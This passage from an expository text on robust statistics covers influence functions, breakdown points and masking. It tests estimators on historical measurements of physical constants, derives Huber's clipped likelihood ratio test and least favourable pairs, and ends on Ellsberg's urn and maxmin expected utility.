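The influence function of an M-estimator is $\psi$, rescaled. For clean normal data with standard deviation 1, the Huber estimate's influence rises in a straight line and levels off at $k/(2\Phi(k)-1)$, which is 1.73 for $k=1.5$. The median's influence is $-1.25$ below the centre and $+1.25$ above it. This jump is a small defect because it makes the median sensitive to rounding in the central readings.

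A value that the trimmed mean deletes can still affect the result, because it changes which other values are deleted. In the sleep data without the 4.6, trimming one value from each end of the remaining nine removes 0.0 and 2.4 and gives 1.26. With the 4.6 included, trimming removes it instead of the 2.4, and the result rises to 1.40. In large samples, the trimmed mean has the same influence function as a Huber estimate with $k$ at the trimming point, which is 1.28 standard deviations for 10% trimming.

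Hampel called the largest absolute value of the influence function the *gross-error sensitivity*, $\gamma^*$. A small share $\varepsilon$ of bad observations, placed as harmfully as possible, moves the estimate by about $\varepsilon\gamma^*$. For the median at 5% contamination, this gives 0.063 standard deviations, close to the exact value of 0.066.

### The most efficient estimate with limited influence

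The large-sample variance of an estimate equals its average squared influence, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IF}^2]$, so the influence function determines both the estimate's accuracy on clean data and the damage a bad reading can do. According to an obituary from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Hampel used the function in his thesis to look for the estimate with the lowest variance among those whose influence never exceeds a chosen bound $c$.

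For the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the answer takes a few lines. Scale $\psi$ so that $\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X)]=1$, which makes the influence function equal to $\psi$. Integration by parts turns this condition into $\mathbb{E}[X\psi(X)]=1$. Then for any constant $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi(X)-aX)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)^2]-2a+a^2 .$$

For fixed $a$, the $\psi$ closest to the line $ax$ has the lowest variance. If $\psi$ must also stay between $-c$ and $c$, the closest choice follows the line until it reaches $\pm c$ and then stays there. The scaling condition determines $a$. The result is Huber's $\psi$ again, derived without using a least favourable distribution or symmetric errors.

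The sensitivity can be made finite with almost no increase in variance on clean data. At $k=3$ the variance is 0.04% above the mean's, while the sensitivity drops from infinity to 3.0. At $k=1.5$ the variance is 1.04 and the sensitivity 1.73, and at $k=1$ they are 1.11 and 1.46. Reaching the lowest possible sensitivity, 1.25, requires the median, which raises the variance much more, to 1.57.

Even when influence is bounded, a reading of 46 can have as much influence as one of 2.4. Hampel addressed this by bringing $\psi$ back down to zero for distant readings. In the version he labelled 25A, influence grows with distance up to 2.5 median deviations from the estimate, stays constant up to 4.5, then declines steadily to zero at 9.5. For the sleep data, those distances are 1.0, 1.8 and 3.8 hours. The estimate is 1.29, and the reading of 4.6 lies 3.3 hours from it, where it has about a quarter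 of the maximum influence. If that reading were 5.0, the estimate would fall to 1.26, and from about 5.1 upwards the reading would have no effect.

Such an estimate rejects outliers gradually, whereas a conventional rejection rule keeps an observation in full up to some distance and discards it beyond that. In 1970–71, Hampel, Huber, Tukey and Peter Bickel ran a seminar at Princeton that led to a large simulation study of about 70 estimates under some 20 error distributions, mostly in samples of 20. Follow-up runs included conventional rejection rules, which did about as well as the descending estimates when the bad values lay far from the rest. When the distribution had a little extra probability in its flanks, where good and bad readings mix, the rules did considerably worse than many other robust estimates. Huber estimates and trimmed means did quite well throughout, but they lost efficiency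 unnecessarily when there were distant outliers.

A weakness of descending estimates is that their equation can have several solutions. With a reading of 46 in the sleep data, $T=1.26$ solves it, and so does $T=46$, because every other patient's reading is too far from 46 to have any influence there. The usual safeguard is to start the calculation at the median.

### The number of bad observations

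Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the *breakdown point* as the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single observation can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. For a trimmed mean, it is the share trimmed from each end. If the 2.4 and the 4.6 both became 46, the 10% trimmed mean would delete only one of them and would be 6.85. The Huber estimate would stay at 1.38, because both values already have the maximum influence it allows.

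| Estimate | Gross-error sensitivity | Variance on clean data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.57 | 0.50 |

If the true centre could be anywhere, no estimate can keep its error bounded when half the readings are bad. Suppose half the readings follow the clean distribution and the other half repeat the same pattern 1,000 hours higher. The data don't show which half is genuine, and the gap could have been any size. Smaller shares of bad readings create the same kind of ambiguity, which no estimate of the centre can avoid either.

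Hampel put the typical error rate at 5–10%, but rates vary widely. The industrial statistician Cuthbert Daniel, whom he cites, regarded anything from under 1% to 20% as usual, and mentioned as a rarity one set of about 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong. An estimator's breakdown point needs to be higher than the expected error rate, because the number of errors varies from sample to sample. At a rate of 10%, a sample of ten contains two or more errors with probability 26%, and two on the same side are enough to ruin the 10% trimmed mean. Hampel considered a breakdown point of one half usually desirable and achievable.

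His 1971 paper also contains a more basic requirement, *qualitative robustness*: a small change in the distribution of the data should cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, whatever the sample size. "Small" here refers to the *Prokhorov distance*, the smallest $r$ for which

$$Q(A)\le P(A^r)+r\quad\text{for every event }A,$$

where $A^r$ contains all values within $r$ of $A$. Like a Lévy neighbourhood, it covers both gross errors and rounding. Hampel proved that an estimate meets the requirement if it is a continuous function of the distribution in this sense.

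The mean is not continuous at any distribution, because moving a tiny share of the probability far enough can shift the mean by any amount. The mean deviation is not continuous either, although it did better than the standard deviation in Tukey's comparison. The median is continuous wherever it is unique, but if the readings are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the slightest change can flip it from one to the other. Because continuity is a pass-or-fail requirement, it cannot help in choosing between the median and a Huber estimate.

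### What the two approaches miss

Huber fixed a neighbourhood of the model and found the best estimate for it, while Hampel studied how estimates behave at the model itself and at the point where they break down. *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* (Huber, 1972) discusses both approaches, presenting the influence curve as a basic heuristic tool alongside Huber's minimax results.

A plot of an estimate's worst-case bias against the contaminated share shows how the approaches fit together. The slope at zero is the gross-error sensitivity, and the curve goes to infinity at the breakdown point. Neither number is much use between those two points. For the median, multiplying the sensitivity by a share of 20% predicts a bias of 0.25 standard deviations, but the true worst case is 0.32. At 40%, the prediction is 0.50 and the true worst case is 0.97, so the median may be wrong by almost a whole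 standard deviation even though it has not broken down. Huber's fixed neighbourhood covers this middle range directly, but it requires guessing the share in advance. His original variance result also requires the errors to be symmetric.

Looking at observations one at a time can also fail because outliers can hide one another. A common rule rejects any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a sample of ten, this rule can never reject anything, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation so much that no value can lie more than $9/\sqrt{10}=2.85$ standard deviations from the mean. The 4.6 is at 2.5. If the two largest values both became 46, each would lie only 1.9 standard deviations away and would look less suspicious than the 4.6 does now. Statisticians call this *masking*. Measuring distance from the median, in units of the rescaled median deviation, avoids the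 problem. On that scale the 4.6 is 5.6 units out, and the two readings of 46 would be 75 units out.

### When the distant value is correct

None of this shows that the 4.6 was a mistake. *The First t-Test* (Senn and Richardson, 1994) reprints the original table, in which the value belongs to patient 9. This patient slept 1.1 hours without a drug, 1.1 on the first drug, 5.7 on the second and 5.8 on a third preparation, which was another form of the second drug. Each figure is an average over five to eight nights. A copying error is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, so the second drug very probably did help this patient far more than the first. Cushny also mentions in his lecture notes that individuals varied a good deal in their response to the drug.

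The 4.6 then belongs to the clean distribution, and the choice between 1.3 and 1.6 hours depends on the target. The better forecast of what a typical patient gains is 1.3. An asylum that wants to know the total sleep gained across all its patients needs the mean, even if ten patients give a poor estimate of it.

Student had mislabelled the columns, an error that no estimate, robust or not, could have found, because all ten numbers were correct. He and Fisher believed they were comparing two mirror-image forms of one drug, hyoscyamine, but the figures came from hyoscyamine and a different drug, hyoscine. Fisher learned of this from a reader's letter at the end of 1934, when his book was in its fifth edition.

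Hampel warned about populations in which extreme values are both real and important. His example was income, which has practically no upper limit. Suppose 99 households earn 30,000 a year and one earns 3 million. The mean is 59,700 and the median is 30,000, so a tax office that estimated total income by multiplying the median by 100 would miss about half of it. For problems that require the expected value, Hampel saw no remedy except to find a suitable model or, where permissible, cut the distribution off. Otherwise, he thought, one could only study the tails with great care and "hope and pray".

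The influence function is also useful in the opposite direction, for finding out which observations a result depends on, so that someone can check them. Machine-learning researchers apply it in this way to trace a trained model's prediction back to its training examples. Let the parameters $\theta$ minimise the average of a loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ over the training examples $z$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the prediction. Giving one example slightly more weight changes the prediction at the rate

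$$-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. With $\ell=\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ and $f(\theta)=\theta$, this reduces to $z-\theta$, the influence function of the mean. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse, and neither is guaranteed for a large neural network. With a billion parameters, $H$ has a billion rows, so in practice researchers must approximate it. Masking is a problem here as well: if a hundred near-identical documents support the same prediction, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

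## Robust estimators tested on historical measurements of physical constants

Nobody knows the true average effect of Cushny's sleeping drugs, so we cannot tell from the ten patients whether 1.3 hours is a better estimate than 1.6. To test estimators against a known value, we can generate artificial data around a centre chosen in advance or use old measurements of a quantity that physicists now know almost exactly.

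The Princeton seminar of 1970–71 used data it generated itself. David Andrews proposed the project just before Christmas 1970, and it had to be finished by early June. Huber recalls that most of the participants would rather have studied regression, but only a narrow problem had a chance of being finished in that time. The book, *Robust Estimates of Location* (1972), covers some 68 estimators in about 40 situations, each a combination of an error distribution and a sample size. According to its introduction, as quoted by the bookseller ZVAB, some estimators could be worked out by hand while others needed a great deal of computer time, and the sample sizes they suited ranged from five to more than a hundred.

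The random variation in the simulations was easily larger than the differences between estimators that the group wanted to measure. Tukey got round this with what he called Monte Carlo swindles, which use information that the person running the simulation has and the imaginary statistician lacks. Let each reading be $X_i=Y_i/Z_i$, where $Y_i$ is standard normal and $Z_i$ is independent of it. (Tukey's mixture has $Z_i=1$ for ordinary readings and $Z_i=1/3$ for the wider ones.) Someone who knows every $Z_i$ can compute the ideal weighted mean, $M=\sum Z_i^2X_i/\sum Z_i^2$. Now take any estimate $T$ that moves by the same amount as the data when all the readings shift together. Once the $Z_i$ are fixed, $M$ and $T-M$ are independent, so the mean squared error of $T$ around the true centre, 0, is

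$$\mathbb{E}[T^2]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sum Z_i^2}\right]+\mathbb{E}[(T-M)^2].$$

The first term is the same for every estimator and is exactly $1/n$ for clean normal data. Only the second term, which is small for a good estimator, has to be estimated by simulation.

No such trick helps with choosing the distributions. Tukey wanted compromise estimators that would do well on distributions ranging from the normal to the very heavy-tailed. Huber had to persuade him to include Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Tukey thought was too close to the normal to be worth including. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too heavy-tailed to be of practical interest. Any ranking of the 68 estimators depends on how heavy-tailed data are in practice.

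According to Huber, Tukey later advised that efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same to a user, and that it matters little which robust method people use as long as they use one. He was happy for people to run a classical and a robust method routinely and to think hard only when the two disagreed. Hampel (1997), in *Is statistics too difficult?*, complains that large computer packages came to include "ridiculously many" robust estimates of location while leaving out the robust regression methods that people needed.

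### Twenty data sets with a known answer

Simulations alone don't show which of the simulated distributions resembles real measurement error. To address this, Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, used twenty sets of historical measurements of the sun's parallax from 1761, the mean density of the earth from 1798, and the speed of light from around 1880. (The sun's parallax is the angle that the earth's radius would span as seen from the sun, and it gives the sun's distance.) He applied eleven estimators to each set and compared the results with the current values of the constants. MacKay and Oldford (2000), in *Scientific Method, Statistical Method and the Speed of Light*, describe this as the extremely rare position of "knowing the answer".

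Light trimming came out somewhat better than the plain mean. But the mean itself compared favourably with many of the recent proposals.

That is surprising, because the Huber estimate clearly beat the mean on Tukey's mixture. One of the data sets largely explains the difference.

### Newcomb's 66 readings

Between 24 July and 5 September 1882, the astronomer Simon Newcomb timed light over a path of 7.44242 kilometres. *Historical Data Sets* reprints the 66 results of this third series as nanoseconds above 24,800. Sixty-four of them lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −44 and −2. The modern value on this scale is 33.02, after Stigler's allowance for Newcomb's corrections. Near that value, an error of one nanosecond changes the computed speed of light by about 12 km/s.

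According to *Newcomb, self-educated polymath, and his data*, Newcomb threw out the −44 and kept the −2. The table gives four estimates under his choice and the two alternatives. The brackets show how far each estimate falls below the modern value. The Huber estimate takes its spread from the median deviation, as it did for the sleep data.

| Estimate | All 66 readings | Without −44 | Without −44 and −2 |
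|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.21 (6.81) | 27.29 (5.73) | 27.75 (5.27) |
| 10% trimmed mean | 27.43 (5.59) | 27.55 (5.47) | 27.67 (5.35) |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 27.39 (5.63) | 27.52 (5.50) | 27.71 (5.31) |
| Median | 27.0 (6.02) | 27.0 (6.02) | 27.5 (5.52) |

The robust estimates work as intended, since deleting both strays moves the mean by 1.5 nanoseconds and none of the other estimates by more than half a nanosecond. The 10% trimmed mean of all 66 readings is also closer to the truth than the plain mean, in line with Stigler's general finding. Yet every entry in the table is more than five nanoseconds too low. The mean of all the readings gives a speed about 82 km/s too high, and deleting both strays only reduces the error to about 64 km/s.

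With all 66 readings, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 23.6 to 28.9. Removing the two strays shrinks it to less than half that length, 26.5 to 29.0. The modern value lies above both intervals, 5.1 standard errors from the first mean and 8.3 from the second, so removing the strays makes the estimate look more certain even though it is still wrong.

*A Measure Of Relative Efficiency For Location Of A Single Sample* also compares estimators on real data. It applies trimmed means and Huber estimates to seven data sets from education and psychology, and ranks them by how narrow their confidence intervals are. Lightly trimmed means gave narrower intervals than heavily trimmed ones, and Huber estimates gave narrower intervals still. Narrowness is a sensible criterion if the intervals are centred in the right place. We can check this for the physical constants, which have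 modern values, but usually not for data from education or psychology. For the constants, the narrower interval misses the modern value by more standard errors.

### An error that most readings share

Of Newcomb's 66 readings, 58 fall below the true value of 33.02, so his error was mostly *systematic*, meaning it repeated from reading to reading, rather than the result of a few outliers.

Could one describe it as Huber contamination anyway? Suppose the clean distribution is symmetric around the modern value. Half of the clean readings then fall above it. If a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all the readings is clean, at least $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ of the total should be above 33.02. Only 8 of 66 are, or 12%, so taking that share at face value,

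$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\le 0.12,\qquad \varepsilon\ge 0.76 .$$

At least three quarters of the readings would have to count as bad, which is well above a breakdown point of one half. No estimator that relies on most of the readings being good can recover from that much contamination.

A Lévy neighbourhood allows for the error more naturally, since its sideways allowance $\delta$ lets every reading move. With $\delta=5.3$ nanoseconds, a small $\varepsilon$ covers the stray readings. But the larger neighbourhood doesn't lead to a better estimate. If the bulk of the readings centres on 27.75 and all of them may be off by up to 5.3 in the same direction, the true value could be anywhere from about 22.5 to 33. The safest choice is the middle, which is roughly where the ordinary robust estimates already are. Newcomb would gain only a wider interval, which would just reach the modern value if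 he had known how large a $\delta$ to allow.

*Comparing the data of Michelson and Newcomb* cites Youden's 1972 point that the intervals scientists reported for physical constants covered random error but left out systematic error, which was typically larger.

Systematic error also weakens Stigler's comparison as a test of the estimators. Newcomb's offset is about one standard deviation of his 64 ordinary readings. For a sample of 20 from Tukey's mixture with 10% contamination and an offset of that size, the large-sample variances give a mean squared error of $1+1.80/20=1.09$ for the mean and $1+1.31/20=1.07$ for the Huber estimate. The Huber estimate's error is then only about 2% lower than the mean's, compared with 27% lower without the offset, and twenty data sets are far too few to detect a 2% difference reliably. The mean's respectable showing is therefore weak evidence that it handles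 strays well, because the handling of strays may have made little difference to the total error. Stigler was aware of the problem and examined the bias of his data sets as well as their departures from normality.

Luck also affects how close an estimate comes to the true constant. Newcomb's two outliers err in the same direction as his systematic error, so discounting them brings an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose they had instead been as far above the other readings as they were below, at 99.5 and 57.5. The mean of all 66 readings would be 29.3, only 3.7 below the modern value, while the robust estimates would all be about 5 below it. The mean would then score best on distance from the true constant, because the two outliers would offset part of the systematic error.

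### How many tests were there?

Stigler had less independent evidence than his twenty data sets suggest. Albert Michelson made 100 determinations of the speed of light on 18 days in June and early July 1879. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* explains that Stigler split them into five sets of 20 for convenience, and that several later researchers mistook the split for part of the experiment. A quarter of the data sets therefore come from one man's apparatus over four weeks, and can hardly count as five separate tests. All but 2 of the 100 values are above the modern one, so by the argument used for Newcomb, at least 96% of them would have to be contamination.

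Even the modern value used for comparison is debatable. Michelson averaged his measurements in air and then added 92 km/s to get the speed in a vacuum. Subtracting the same amount from today's vacuum speed gives about 299,700 km/s, the figure used for that count. DASL's *Michelson*, a page from a library of teaching data, reports that Stigler used 299,734.5 instead. It also notes that the 100 values rest on widely differing numbers of observations, so treating them as equally reliable is a simplification.

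The readings within a set are not independent either. Newcomb had noticed this in astronomical data, and Hampel credits him with describing at length the "semisystematic errors" that groups of observations share. His own light measurements provide an example. His assistant, Ensign Holcombe, made four of them on 31 July 1882, including the −2 and the longest time in the series, 40. The −2 therefore looks more like part of a problem with that day's measurements than an isolated error. Yet Newcomb, who weighted each reading for quality, gave his highest weight only to the last of those four and zero weight only to the −44.

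This does not make simulation the better test, because the Princeton data had a centre that was correct by construction and so could not contain systematic error. A fairer test on real measurements would need many more quantities with known values and separate sources of error. Smith and Iglewicz (1982), in *An Effective Classroom Technique for Comparison of Robust Estimators*, proposed a modest version in which students run simple experiments with known true answers and compare estimators as Stigler did.

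Information about the apparatus is often more useful to a working scientist than a robust estimator. Henry Cavendish's 29 determinations of the earth's density, from 1798, have a mean of 5.45 g/cm³ and a median of 5.46, compared with a modern value of about 5.51. Trimming 10% from each end also gives 5.46. After the first six determinations, Cavendish replaced a suspension wire with a stiffer one. The mean of the remaining 23 is 5.48, which halves the error. With so few readings the improvement could be due to chance, but the change of wire is a reason to examine the first six separately, whatever their values. Two of them, 5.50 and 5.61, look ordinary, and no rule for discounting outliers would have discounted them.

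In 1924, Michelson measured the speed of light again with similar but improved techniques. His value for a vacuum was 299,796 km/s, less than 4 km/s from today's value.

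## Choosing between two hypotheses with unreliable data

Many measurements serve only to choose between two courses of action, not to estimate a quantity such as the speed of light. Suppose the gardener takes over a second garden and must order seeds before knowing its climate. June noon temperatures there have a mean of either 20 °C (ordinary) or 23 °C (hot), with a standard deviation of 3 °C in both cases. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, published a year after his paper on location, Huber (1965) asked how to make such a choice when some of the readings may be bad.

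Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of clean readings in the ordinary and the hot climate. The classical test multiplies the likelihood ratios $r(x)=p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ of all the readings and picks the hot climate if the product exceeds a threshold, which is 1 if both mistakes are equally bad. On clean data, no other test has a smaller sum of the two error probabilities. For these two normal distributions,

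$$\log r(x)=\frac{x-21.5}{3},$$

so a reading's weight as evidence grows without limit as it moves away from 21.5. Huber pointed out that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can upset the whole product. His remedy was to clip each ratio, replacing anything below a number $c'$ by $c'$ and anything above a number $c''$ by $c''$. For 5% contamination the right limits are 0.39 and 2.59, as derived below. Here are five readings, the last of them a false 60.

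| Reading (°C) | 17 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 60 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 374,000 | 26,000 |
| Clipped ratio | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 2.59 | 0.31 |

The four sound readings favour the ordinary climate by 14 to 1, but adding the reading of 60 makes the classical test favour the hot climate by 26,000 to 1. After clipping, the five readings together favour the ordinary climate by about 3 to 1.

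More data would not correct the classical test's error. If the climate is ordinary and 5 readings in 100 are false 60s, the false readings add about 64 to the logarithm of the product, while the 95 sound ones subtract only about 47.5 on average. The product therefore tends to favour the wrong answer more strongly as readings accumulate. With clipping, the false readings add 4.8 and the sound ones subtract 30, so the product favours the right answer.

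### The least favourable pair

As with the estimate of a centre, the best limits come from letting an opponent move first. The opponent picks one distribution $Q_0$ from the Huber neighbourhood of the ordinary climate and another, $Q_1$, from that of the hot climate, and tries to make them hard to tell apart. The density of $Q_0$ can never fall below $(1-\varepsilon)p_0$, but the opponent has a share $\varepsilon$ of probability to add. It does most harm where readings already point to the hot climate. The opponent therefore raises the density there until the ratio has come down to a common level $c''$, and does the reverse for $Q_1$:

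$$q_0=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0, & r<c''\\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p_1/c'', & r\ge c''\end{cases}\qquad
q_1=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,p_1, & r>c'\\ c'(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0, & r\le c'.\end{cases}$$

Dividing one by the other gives exactly the clipped ratio, $q_1/q_0=\max(c',\min(c'',r))$. The limits follow from the requirement that each density has total probability 1. In the gardener's case, let $b$ be the temperature at which the upper limit takes effect, in standard deviations above 20. Then

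$$\Phi(b)+e^{1/2-b}\,\Phi(1-b)=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad c''=e^{\,b-1/2},\qquad c'=1/c''.$$

Could a different contamination do more damage to this test? Take any $Q$ in the neighbourhood of the ordinary climate and any level $t$ between the limits. Since $Q$ gives the event $r<t$ at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times its clean probability,

$$Q[r\ge t]\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)P_0[r<t]\ =\ Q_0[r\ge t].$$

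The equality holds because all of $Q_0$'s contamination lies above $c''$. $Q_0$ therefore makes high values of the clipped ratio as probable as they can be. Because this is true for each factor, it is also true for the product of any number of independent factors. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to $Q_1$, so the best test of $Q_0$ against $Q_1$ is minimax at every sample size. The 1964 result was restricted to the variance in large samples and to symmetric errors, but this one is not.

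The next table gives the limits for several shares. Its last column compares the number of readings the clipped test needs in the worst case with the number the classical test needs on clean data to reach the same small error probability. In large samples, each additional reading multiplies the error probability by about $\int\sqrt{q_0q_1}$, which is 0.882 for the clean pair and 0.937 for the least favourable pair at a 5% share.

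| Share ε | Most one reading can count | Clipping below and above | Readings needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9 to 1 | 16.8 °C and 26.2 °C | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 to 1 | 18.6 °C and 24.4 °C | 1.9 |
| 0.10 | 1.9 to 1 | 19.6 °C and 23.4 °C | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.3 to 1 | 20.8 °C and 22.2 °C | 21 |

When the contaminated share reaches about 0.28, the two neighbourhoods meet, and no number of readings can tell the hypotheses apart. Total variation neighbourhoods meet earlier, at a radius of 0.19, which is half the total variation distance between the clean distributions. Huber found the least favourable pair for these neighbourhoods too. At a radius of 0.05, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio is 2.26, compared with 2.59 under 5% contamination.

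Huber did not explain how to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024) give a method in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*. The clipped ratio has an expected value of exactly 1 under $Q_0$, because $\int (q_1/q_0)\,q_0=\int q_1=1$, and at most 1 under any other contamination of the ordinary climate. Multiplying together the ratios from successive readings therefore cannot raise the product's expected value, and by a classical inequality the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The gardener can check the product after every reading and declare the climate hot once it reaches 20, with a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. At 5% contamination this takes at least four readings, because the product can be no more than 17 after three.

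### When such a pair exists

The proof worked because one distribution, $Q_0$, was the worst for every level $t$. In other neighbourhoods the worst distribution may depend on the level. Suppose the ordinary climate could have 10% hot days and 40% warm ones, or 20% hot and 20% warm, or any mixture of the two patterns. The probability of a hot day is highest under the second pattern, at 20%, but the probability of a warm or hot day is highest under the first, at 50%, and no mixture reaches both values.

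Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition that rules this out. Let $w(A)$ be the *upper probability* of an event $A$, the highest probability that any member of the neighbourhood gives it. The function $w$ is a *2-alternating capacity* if, besides some continuity requirements,

$$w(A\cup B)+w(A\cap B)\ \le\ w(A)+w(B)$$

for all events $A$ and $B$. If both neighbourhoods consist of all the distributions that lie below such a function, a least favourable pair exists.

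Buja's *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem* (1986) gives a short proof that the usual neighbourhoods satisfy the inequality. For any non-empty event $A$, the upper probability is $(1-\varepsilon)P(A)+\varepsilon$ under Huber contamination and $P(A)+\varepsilon$, capped at 1, under total variation. Both have the form $f(P(A))$ with $f$ concave. The probabilities of $A\cap B$ and $A\cup B$ have the same total as those of $A$ and $B$ but lie further apart, so $f$ has a smaller sum over the first pair. The continuity requirements of the 1973 theorem excluded even Huber contamination on the whole real line, a gap that Buja also closed.

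A KL ball fails the condition. The distribution in the ball that gives an event its highest probability raises the density by one constant factor inside the event and lowers it by another outside. This uses up the whole radius on that one event, so another level $t$ needs a different distribution. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) reports that no minimax test without randomisation exists for KL neighbourhoods, even with a single reading. A randomised minimax test exists for one reading but does not extend to several, which leaves only guarantees about how fast the errors vanish in very large samples. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) finds that the single-reading test flattens the likelihood ratio near 1, where the evidence is weak anyway, and does not clip the extremes. It gives no protection against a false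 60, which lies outside every KL ball around the clean distribution.

The condition is necessary only if a least favourable pair must exist against every possible alternative. Augustin (1999), in *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*, shows that many statisticians misread a theorem when they took the condition to be necessary in every case. A particular problem may have a pair even when the condition fails, as with the half-degree offset. If the thermometer may read up to half a degree too high or too low, the ordinary climate has a recorded mean between 19.5 and 20.5 and the hot one between 22.5 and 23.5. The least favourable pair is the two normal distributions with means 20.5 and 22.5, and it requires no clipping.

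### How many readings, and what the opponent knows

The limits $c'$ and $c''$ come from equations that rarely have a closed-form solution, so it is hard to see how the number of readings needed depends on $\varepsilon$. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied how many readings are needed to bring the sum of the two worst-case error probabilities down to 0.1. Up to a constant factor, this number is the reciprocal of the squared Hellinger distance between the least favourable pair, $\sum(\sqrt{q_0}-\sqrt{q_1})^2$.

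A small increase in contamination can sharply raise the number of readings needed. In their example, three outcomes have probabilities $\tfrac12-10\varepsilon$, $\tfrac12+8\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ under one hypothesis, and $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0 under the other. The third outcome is rare, but in clean data it proves the first hypothesis. An opponent with a total variation radius of $\varepsilon$ can make it equally frequent under both hypotheses, and the remaining differences are so slight that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ readings are needed. At a radius of $0.9\varepsilon$, the third outcome still helps distinguish the hypotheses. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, increasing the radius from $0.9\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of readings needed by about 17.

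Similar jumps occur even when the third outcome is not conclusive, as when it has probability $3\varepsilon$ under one hypothesis and $\varepsilon$ under the other, with the remaining probabilities adjusted to suit. But if the contaminated share $\varepsilon$ is at most a ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between the clean distributions, contamination changes the number of readings required by no more than a constant factor. For the gardener that limit is 2.6%. Above the limit, a wrong value of $\varepsilon$ can make a test useless. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that for some pairs of distributions, the two error probabilities of a test designed for a share just below the true one add up to nearly 1 in large samples. Someone who knows only a range for the share must collect enough readings for the upper end of that range. Chen et al. note that the share cannot be estimated from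 the data when the contaminating distribution is unspecified, and they propose a test that does not use the share.

An opponent who sees the whole sample before deciding which readings to corrupt gains very little over a blind one. For any fixed margin, say 1%, the number of readings needed against such an opponent lies, up to constant factors, between the numbers needed against blind opponents whose shares are 1% smaller and 1% larger. Near a jump, though, even a slightly larger share can require many more readings. Similarly, Vallinayagam and colleagues find that total variation contamination at $\varepsilon$ is no harder than Huber contamination at $2\varepsilon$, again up to a constant. They also derive the least favourable pair for data that have gone missing selectively, as when a thermometer fails to record the coldest days.

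### From faulty readings to uncertain beliefs

So far we have used the neighbourhood to describe what might be wrong with the data. Economists and philosophers use the same mathematics to describe a person who cannot settle on one probability. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its colour wins $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

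No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Yellow wins in both bets of the second choice, so it doesn't affect that comparison. Suppose instead that the person considers every proportion of black to yellow possible, so that the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and values each bet by its lowest expected prize. Red is then worth $33 and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" $33, so the person has both common preferences.

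Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. They consider acts, each of which assigns a lottery to every possible state of the world. Four of their axioms are standard. Preferences rank all acts consistently, vary continuously, favour an act that is better in every state, and are not indifferent between everything. The other two carry the theory:

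- *Certainty independence*: if a person prefers $f$ to $g$, the preference survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with an act $h$ that gives the same lottery in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Standard expected utility theory requires the first axiom to hold for every $h$, and Ellsberg's urn shows why that is too strong. Consider two gambles that each start with a coin toss. Heads gives a bet on yellow in both, while tails gives a bet on red in the first and on black in the second. The first gamble is a half-chance of a bet on "red or yellow", and the second is a half-chance of a bet on "black or yellow". Mixing with yellow therefore turns Ellsberg's comparison of red with black into his other comparison, and the preference reverses. The weaker axiom permits this reversal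 because a bet on yellow does not give the same lottery in every state. The second axiom expresses a preference for hedging. Tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, whereas either bet alone might have no chance of winning.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the six axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed convex set $C$ of probabilities such that the person ranks acts by

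$$\min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

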